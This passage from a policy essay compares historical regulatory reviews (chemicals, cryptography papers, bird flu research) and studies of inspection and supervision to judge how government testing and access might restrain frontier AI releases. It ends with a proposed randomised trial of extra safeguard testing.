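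We cannot credit the EPA with all of the withdrawals. Some companies withdrew a notice after officials indicated they were planning controls. Others were unsure the chemical would sell well enough to pay for the tests the EPA wanted. Companies also often drop a chemical for reasons of their own. They had begun making only about 20,000 of the more than 40,000 substances the EPA had reviewed. But GAO's count leaves out chemicals that companies never submitted because they expected trouble.

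A comparison of how the EPA handled new and existing chemicals suggests that the agency could act much more easily before a chemical was on the market. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the agency began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of them, and had used its main power to restrict chemicals on only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. The agency and the industry were the same, but the law required more proof to restrict existing chemicals, and customers had come to depend on many of them. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference was due to timing alone.

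The reviews also shared a weakness with AI testing. The EPA judged a chemical by the amounts and uses the company expected. Unless the agency had issued a special rule, the company could later make far more of it, or sell it for other uses, without sending a new notice.

In 2016 Congress began requiring the EPA to make a formal decision on each new chemical before a company could manufacture it. The agency had previously made such decisions on only about 20 per cent of submissions, and its workload rose about fivefold, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. In 2023 GAO reported that the EPA typically completed less than 10 per cent of its reviews within 90 days. The delays affected harmless chemicals as well as dangerous ones.

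The number of notices companies send has also fallen, from about 1,300 a year up to 2004 to about 300 a year between the reform and November 2024, based on GAO's total of 2,623 for the later period. The reform may have discouraged some companies, but these averages don't show when the fall began or what caused it.

The parallel with AI is too pessimistic in one respect. The EPA had to screen more than a thousand notices a year, most of which included no test data. Officials who review frontier models have only a few major releases to assess, and can run their own tests on each.

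### Cryptography papers

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new methods of encryption. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Researchers did not need permission to publish, but the law treated cryptography with military uses as a munition, and exporting it required a licence.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes how Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers before its 1977 symposium, warning that the organisers and speakers might be prosecuted under the export law. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium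 went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back the presenters in court, but the government took no action.

Officials went further with patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

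The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 it objected to two grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had submitted to the National Science Foundation, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. The foundation funded both, but it made Adleman agree to show it any results that might need to be secret and to hold them back for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to these terms and negotiated different ones.

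By then a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's top lawyer, was looking for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, and could still publish regardless of its decision. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

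By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein counts papers, not authors, so it is unclear how many researchers took part. But the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation seems to have been wide. Still, a researcher with an alarming result might have been the least willing to submit it, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

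It's hard to say how much the threats contributed. They showed researchers that the government had other ways to interfere, which may have made a voluntary system look attractive. But the government had let the symposium go ahead and had backed down over the patents, so by 1980 the threats cannot have been very frightening. Some researchers may simply have wanted to avoid harming national security. MIT was already sending all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

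The main difference from AI is the officials' expertise. The NSA made and broke codes itself, so it could judge a cryptography paper at least as well as most of the people who wrote one, whereas private companies lead the technology in AI. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked the features that helped in cryptography: a small group of researchers, a technically competent agency and few problem papers. Frontier AI does have a similarly small number of developers, and the NSA's director now also decides which models the June 2026 order covers.

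### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely spreads between people but has killed many of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its to *Nature*.

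The authors and the journals decided whether to publish. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on such research, could not stop publication, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the blog emptywheel. *Science* itself asked for the board's advice, Science Chronicle (2016) reports.

On 30 November 2011 the board asked *Science* to remove the methods and the specific mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The government made the same request to both journals on 20 December. The journals and the authors agreed, provided that researchers who needed the details could still get them, according to Scientific American (2012). CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*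 quotes a member of Fouchier's team as saying that the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year.

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full (Butler and Ledford, 2012), and Richards's *Bird Flu Papers to Publish* reports that the board also cleared Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, more than six months after the board's first request. Ordinary revisions would have taken some of that time anyway.

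The request therefore delayed publication even though no American law backed it, but it did not keep the details secret in the end. Whether this was a failure depends on which of the board's two decisions was right. One of Kawaoka's altered viruses infected ferrets through the air but killed none of them, according to a New York Times report quoted by emptywheel. If the board had asked for too much in November, the delay gave it time to correct its mistake.

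Secrecy would have been hard to maintain anyway. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September, before the board made its request. The board also learned that other research on how H5N1 spreads was close to publication, and considered asking for a wider pause, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012).

The officials had some leverage. The US government had funded both teams and would decide on their future grants. The Dutch government had a binding power, which it used to make Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

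This case resembles the release of an open-weight model, because neither a published method nor released weights can be recalled. It tells us less about closed models, which the developer can still restrict after launch. Delay also hurts an AI developer more than a scientist. A scientist who publishes six months late may lose some credit to a rival, while a developer who waits that long could lose a large part of a model's commercial life.

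### How the four cases compare

All four began with a default of release, but it took very different things to hold the release up.

| Case | What it took to hold up the release | Officials' expertise | Threat in reserve | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A letter listing deficiencies | Good at judging evidence, but knew less about the drug | Formal refusal | Supplies from abroad |
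| New chemicals | A finding of possible risk or wide exposure | Experienced, but had little data | Orders and court injunctions | Varied by chemical |
| Cryptography | The author's consent | At least equal to the authors' | Export law, secrecy orders, funding | A few dozen researchers |
| Bird flu | The authors' and journals' consent | Strong | Funding, and a Dutch export licence | Two teams, with more work nearing publication |

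The officials with the most expertise did not restrain releases the most. Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than its makers should have, yet kept it off the market, while the NSA asked for changes to very few papers. Expertise may still matter. The NSA may have found little to object to, and an agency with less expertise might have tried to hold back many more papers, most of them harmless.

Modest powers that officials were willing to use worked better than severe threats they did not carry out. The FDA never had to formally refuse thalidomide, because Merrell could not sell the drug while its application was incomplete. The government threatened cryptographers with prison but then backed down.

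Even in the most successful case, officials could not control every source of what they were reviewing. The FDA could not protect an American who brought thalidomide home from Europe. The board reviewing the bird flu papers had to consider that someone else might soon publish similar results.

### Does the default matter more than contact?

The thalidomide case suggests that delay can restrain a risky release even when officials are missing important facts. The company kept such facts from the FDA, but the agency's delay still kept the drug off the US market. The EPA's record also suggests that review before release helps, since the agency acted far more often on new chemicals than on existing ones. But in both cases release was the default unless officials acted, so neither shows the effect of making delay the default. They support the more modest claim that officials restrain more when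 they can delay a release without first having to prove danger.

Some evidence points the other way. The bird flu researchers and journals waited because officials asked them to. The Boeing 737 MAX needed a certificate, but the FAA granted it based on an outdated analysis. Delaying release by default does little good if officials then approve a product based on false or missing information. The FDA's power to delay sales also did not protect patients who took the investigational tablets in a trial the agency barely knew about.

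An invented example shows how contact and the default interact. Suppose that 10 of 100 releases are dangerous. With limited contact, officials recognise 4 of the dangerous releases and remain unsure about the other 6 dangerous ones and 34 safe ones. With deeper contact, they recognise 7 and remain unsure about 3 dangerous releases and 17 safe ones. In both cases, they correctly clear the rest.

| | Default of release | Default of delay |
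|---|---|---|
| Limited contact | Hold up 4 dangerous, no safe | Hold up 10 dangerous, 34 safe |
| Deeper contact | Hold up 7 dangerous, no safe | Hold up 10 dangerous, 17 safe |

If officials have limited contact with developers and releases go ahead by default, changing the default to a hold catches six more dangerous releases but also delays 34 safe ones. Deepening the contact instead catches three more dangerous releases and delays no safe ones. The default therefore matters more if the main aim is to stop dangerous releases and officials are often unsure. It matters less as contact improves, because it only affects cases where officials are undecided. The example also assumes that officials never clear a dangerous release by mistake, although they did so with the 737 MAX.

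Delaying safe products can do a lot of harm. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide*. The new requirement to show that a drug worked may explain much of this fall, and some of the drugs that never reached the market may have been useless. But patients probably also waited longer for some good drugs.

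A government that changes the default therefore needs enough staff to decide quickly. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering an approval system for frontier AI and recommends several preparations before such a system applies to frontier models. The EPA's slow reviews after 2016 are a good reason to follow that advice.

Four cases that differ in so many ways can't settle the question. The thalidomide case is also famous because the drug turned out to be so harmful, and we hear less about reviewers who held up good drugs. Even the success of that review may have depended on who happened to get the application. Helen Taussig, the cardiologist who brought the FDA detailed evidence from Germany, was convinced that the American system would have let thalidomide through. But Warsh points out that Kelsey stressed she was part of a team that used new professional standards.

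The power to restart the review clock repeatedly was essential. With only one restart, Kelsey's time would have run out around January 1961, before she read about the nerve damage. Under the June 2026 order, officials get at most 30 days with an AI model and cannot restart the clock. The American AI Security Act would allow only one extension, but recommendations made under it would generally bind the developer, so a reviewer who asked for a missing safety study in time could still make the company wait for it.

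## Measured effects of inspection and supervision

Case histories can show that officials changed a particular release, but not how often contact has this effect or how large the effect usually is. To measure this, researchers need to compare many firms whose contact with officials varied for reasons unrelated to the firms' conduct. No such study of AI developers is known. The best studies are of workplaces, factories and banks, where there are hundreds of firms to compare.

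Inspectors usually choose whom to visit, and their reasons for choosing can distort estimates of what inspections achieve. Suppose a factory has ten injuries in a normal year and sixteen in an unlucky one. An inspector visits because of the sixteen injuries, and the next year there are ten again. The inspection will seem to have prevented six injuries even if it did nothing. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a document about American workplace inspections, warns that standard comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even when researchers match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences. The simplest remedy is to choose which firms to inspect at random.

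### Random safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selects some workplaces for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs.

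If injuries fell by 9 per cent and their total cost by 26 per cent, the average cost per injury fell by about 19 per cent (0.74/0.91 = 0.81). Inspections may therefore have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. This inference is less certain than the fall in the number of injuries, because a few very expensive claims can make up much of a firm's total cost.

The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. With only 409 firms in each group, they could have missed a small loss, but inspections clearly did not ruin many businesses.

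This is good evidence that official visits can change conduct in favourable conditions. Cal/OSHA enforces binding rules and can fine a firm that breaks them. Its inspectors know what an unguarded saw can do and how to make it safer. Injuries are also common enough for the firm to notice whether a repair has worked. The comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the inspector's advice, and a body like UK AISI could only give advice.

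### More pollution inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second randomised trial, which had a more disappointing result. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than before.

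The limits were strict and binding, so a lack of rules doesn't explain the result. Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

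To estimate how much the regulator's choice of plants mattered, the researchers modeled how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This threefold difference is less certain than the small rise in compliance, which the experiment measured directly, because it depends on the model's assumptions.

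The regulator's judgement was valuable even though its information was poor. This suggests that experienced officials can be right about where to look even when they know much less about a plant than its owner does. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring of pollution would reduce emissions further.

Random selection can't fully explain the Gujarat result, because California's random inspections worked. Cal/OSHA randomly selected workplaces from industries with high injury rates, so officials had already done some targeting. Putting a guard on a machine is also probably cheaper than cleaning up a factory's waste.

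There are so few frontier AI developers that officials mainly have to choose what to examine within each model, rather than which firms to inspect. A few tests by someone who suspects where the safeguards are weak may achieve more than a hundred routine ones. The number of tests a government has run, such as CAISI's 40 or so evaluations, is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

### Who pays the auditor

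The same four researchers got more encouraging results from another trial in Gujarat. Industrial plants had to get environmental audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors. According to 3ie, a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, this arrangement encouraged corruption and led auditors to misreport emissions. When the researchers made the auditors independent of the plants, the reports became more accurate and the plants cut their pollution. The regulator then began changing its rules to make all audits independent.

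This result is relevant to the White House accord of September 2026, under which developers hire their own outside auditors. An AI auditor who depends on a developer for its fee may also be tempted to reassure that developer. Such leniency would be harder to detect than in Gujarat, where someone else could measure a chimney's emissions again, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

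Independent audits might also restrain AI developers less than they restrained polluters. A Gujarat plant with a bad audit report faced a regulator that could enforce binding limits. Under the accord, the report goes to the developer's own board, and no official has to see it.

### Extra attention for the largest bank in a district

Bank supervision resembles AI testing more closely than factory inspection does, because examiners talk regularly to large firms and read their confidential documents. Researchers can't easily assign examiners to banks at random, so they look for cases where the way supervision is organised happens to give some banks more attention than others.

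*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the Federal Reserve's division of the country into districts to study the effect of supervision. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. If two similar banks each had $20 billion in assets, the one that was the largest in its district would get more attention than the one that shared a district with several much larger banks. If the first bank took fewer risks, supervision may be the reason.

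Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans. The share of their loans on which borrowers had fallen behind was 15 to 25 per cent lower than at other banks, and the difference was larger in downturns. Their financial results were also less volatile, yet they grew as fast and were as profitable as the other banks.

The main weakness of this method is that being the biggest bank in a district may affect a bank in other ways, such as by attracting more cautious managers or more attention from the local press. Matching banks by size can't rule this out.

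Supervision may even make a bank more valuable to its owners. Bisetti (2023) found that when the Federal Reserve reduced its monitoring of small banks, their market value relative to book value fell by 7 per cent. The Fed collects and checks banks' financial statements, which helps shareholders monitor the managers. An AI developer might similarly welcome a government test because its chief executive could learn something from it that the product team had missed or played down.

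Banks in these studies were subject to binding rules, and their supervisors could issue formal orders. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, cites research by Delis and others in which banks became less risky after public enforcement actions such as cease-and-desist orders. Some of the benefit of extra supervisory attention may therefore come from orders or the fear of them. Supervisory attention also does not guarantee a good result, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

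### The thrifts that lost their examiners

In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, moved one of its district offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision department left rather than relocate, and that most of the remaining 11 were low-level administrators. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles.

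The office moved for political reasons unrelated to the thrifts' conduct, so researchers could treat the loss of supervision as a natural experiment. The rules did not change and were the same in other districts. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the affected thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and were more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

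In 1986 the regulator sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that the thrifts stopped taking additional risks after the examiners arrived. This makes it more likely that supervision was responsible, but oil prices collapsed in the same year, which would have discouraged risky lending in Texas and Louisiana anyway.

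The study separates the effect of contact from the effect of law, because these thrifts had the same binding rules as the others and lost only the people who checked on them. The rules alone did not keep them careful, so a country that passes an AI law without hiring enough testers may get little benefit from it. The study does not show that contact would have worked without the rules, since the examiners who arrived in 1986 could report violations that had legal consequences.

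Unlike the other studies, this one measured something close to a disaster, since a thrift can fail only once and its failure can cost the insurance fund a great deal. However, thrift failures in the 1980s were common enough to study statistically, unlike catastrophes caused by AI.

### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

The chemical industry is a better test of what happens when the rules are weak. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between good and bad companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with its Responsible Care programme.

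King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but didn't set how much pollution to prevent. A company had to work on reducing waste, for instance, and could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report.

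The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had not expelled anyone. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment. For example, it let chief executives see at a private meeting whose company was behind.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members to see whether this was enough, and found that members did not clean up faster. The results favoured the theory that careless companies would join to improve their image and then do little, over the theory that companies would learn good methods from each other, come to share the programme's values and want to avoid shame. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

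King and Lenox also describe how such a programme can do harm. Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something about each company from its response. Once every company has signed the same code, outsiders can no longer tell them apart this way, and a careless company can use its membership to argue that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". The White House accord could have this effect too, since companies with weak internal teams and companies with strong ones can all describe themselves as signatories.

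Companies in this study chose whether to join the programme, and dirty companies may have been keener to join and may have found it harder to improve. But only a large unmeasured difference between volunteers and other companies would make these results evidence that the programme worked well.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Managers had a reason to listen to the industry's own inspectors because the government could close a plant.

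The chemical industry later strengthened its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later said in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and assess compliance clearly and impartially. The 2026 accord is weak on both discipline and compliance assessment.

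Members of Responsible Care, however, dealt mainly with each other. The programme did not involve regular contact with officials, and no government tester examined members' plants under it. It is therefore better evidence about the accord than about CAISI or UK AISI.

### Surveillance and threats have different effects

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. Using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, they tested whether facilities that had committed on paper to self-regulation then complied better with the law.

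Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

These findings are compatible, even though surveillance is itself a kind of threat, since a facility that inspectors visit often knows they may find and penalise a violation. An explicit threat gives the company a different reason to make the promise. A manager who promises better procedures because she believes in them will probably keep following them when nobody is looking, while one who only wants to avoid a penalty has less reason to continue once the official leaves. Short and Toffel argue that the way officials enforce the law can strengthen or weaken a company's own wish to behave well.

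Another possible explanation is that the companies that volunteered without a threat were already more careful, and that officials threatened the ones they had reason to distrust. If so, removing the threat would not have made the threatened companies more reliable. This explanation is hard to exclude because Short and Toffel's data come from ordinary enforcement, not a randomised trial.

The study also does not show that threats are useless. Keohane and colleagues found that power plants cut their emissions when lawsuits became more likely, and in Segerson and Miceli's model a stronger threat of legislation leads companies to agree to do more. A threat may increase what a company promises but reduce the share it delivers. If a developer would volunteer 10 safeguards and keep 9, or promise 20 under threat and keep 12, the threat still produces three more safeguards, but officials need to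 watch that developer more closely afterwards.

In 2026, Anthropic promised earlier access after an export order had taken its models offline. Its 2024 testing agreement with the US government followed no such order. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that officials should be less confident that Anthropic will keep its 2026 promises without close attention.

The finding about competitors suggests that a developer is more likely to keep its commitments when it can see that officials also examine its rivals. If Meta and Nvidia still have no testing agreements, other developers may be less willing to keep theirs.

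Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties.

### What stood behind the inspectors

These studies differ from AI testing in several ways at once.

| Study | Binding rule behind the contact | Inspectors' understanding of the hazard | Harm or conduct measured |
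|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Yes | Good | Injuries: frequent and mostly small |
| Duflo and colleagues | Yes | Good in general, poor for individual plants | Pollution: continuous |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Yes | Good | Bad loans: frequent and mostly small |
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Yes, and unchanged when the examiners left | Good, but with far too few examiners | Risky lending, and the rarer harm of failure |
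| King and Lenox | None in the programme, though ordinary environmental law applied | No outside inspectors | Pollution: continuous |
| Short and Toffel | Yes | Good | Compliance with air pollution law: routine |

None of the six studies measures the effect of close contact without the power to forbid a release on safety grounds, which is mostly what British and American AI officials have. Five of them examined contact combined with binding law. King and Lenox studied a programme that had neither penalties nor government inspectors. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from their paper that access to AI developers fails, or from the California trial that it works.

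AI hazards are also less well understood than unguarded machines or bad loans, which inspectors had understood for generations. AI testers are still finding out what can go wrong. Duflo and colleagues studied the closest case, a regulator that had binding rules but knew little about each plant's emissions. It still chose its targets well because it could tell roughly which plants were dirtiest. AI testers have less experience to guide such guesses.

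### From hundreds of firms to a handful of releases

Even if the law and the hazard were the same, we couldn't simply apply a 9 per cent reduction to the next AI release, because responses to inspection may have varied widely. The average would be the same if every workplace in California had 9 per cent fewer injuries or if one in ten prevented 90 per cent of its injuries and the rest changed nothing. The difference hardly matters for a state with thousands of workplaces. But if only one AI developer in ten would respond to inspection, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five with testing agreements would.

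A real effect is also almost impossible to detect when harms are rare. Suppose that injuries occur independently and that inspections reduce them by 9 per cent. Researchers would need about 900 injuries in the uninspected group and 820 in the inspected group to have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting the reduction at the usual standard of statistical significance. If AI caused two severe incidents a year in each group, collecting that many cases would take about 450 years.

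A larger effect would still be hard to detect. Suppose that each of 20 risky releases has a 10 per cent chance of causing severe harm without government access and a 5 per cent chance with it. The chance of no severe harm across all 20 releases would be 12 per cent without access and 36 per cent with it. A record free of severe harm would therefore be about three times as likely if access worked, which is some evidence but not enough to convince a sceptic.

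Researchers often study smaller, more frequent problems instead, for example by measuring how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. This is sensible, but reducing small harms may not reduce large ones. A factory can prevent cuts and falls without reducing the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a developer might block thousands of minor cyber requests but miss the one jailbreak that lets a model carry out a long attack.

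A workplace inspector who misses a broken machine guard in March can find it in September, and the firm will have fewer injuries from then on. But officials may get only one look at an AI model before launch, and nobody can undo an open-weight release.

The firms in these studies also affected each other less than AI developers do. An injury prevented at one workplace does not happen at another instead, but a user who can't get a dangerous capability from one AI developer may get it from another, much as leveraged lending moved from banks to other lenders.

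Some of the differences favour AI testing. Because there are so few developers, officials can give each one far more attention than an inspector could give each of hundreds of plants. The stakes are also higher, so even a small effect may justify the work. If a release had a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, reducing that chance by 9 per cent would be worth $90 million on average, nine times CAISI's annual budget, even though nobody could measure the benefit.

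### How to measure the effect of AI testing

No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures how AI developers respond to government testing. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' scores for the 2023 White House pledges, but these cover what companies disclosed and have no comparison group.

Better evidence is possible without waiting for disasters. Officials could hardly leave some dangerous models untested for an experiment, but a trial can select at random within a high-risk group, especially when officials can't inspect everyone in it. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial of federal inspections by Levine, Toffel and Johnson. The inspection programme they studied already targeted the most hazardous workplaces, typically those with injury rates two to four times the national average.

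AI testers could do something similar within each model. Suppose that five developers each release four models a year and that officials divide each model's safeguards into five areas, giving 100 cases a year. Every case would get a basic test before launch, and a random half would also get an extra week of attack by experts. After launch, a separate team would try to break the safeguards in all 100 cases. If the safeguards in the 50 cases with extra testing took much longer to break, officials could reasonably attribute the difference to that testing.

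The trial would have to measure repairs, though, because it couldn't detect a change in the number of catastrophes. It might also underestimate the benefit. A developer that learned of a flaw in its biology safeguards might fix the same flaw in its cyber safeguards, and the comparison would show no difference between the two areas even though both had improved. The same would happen if a developer didn't know which areas officials would choose and strengthened all of them beforehand.

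Researchers would need to see the testers' findings, even if the public could not. The thrift study depended on records of examinations, and Hirtle and colleagues used data on how supervisors spent their time. CAISI could keep similar records of what it tested, found and asked for, and what the developer changed, and release them once they were no longer useful to attackers.
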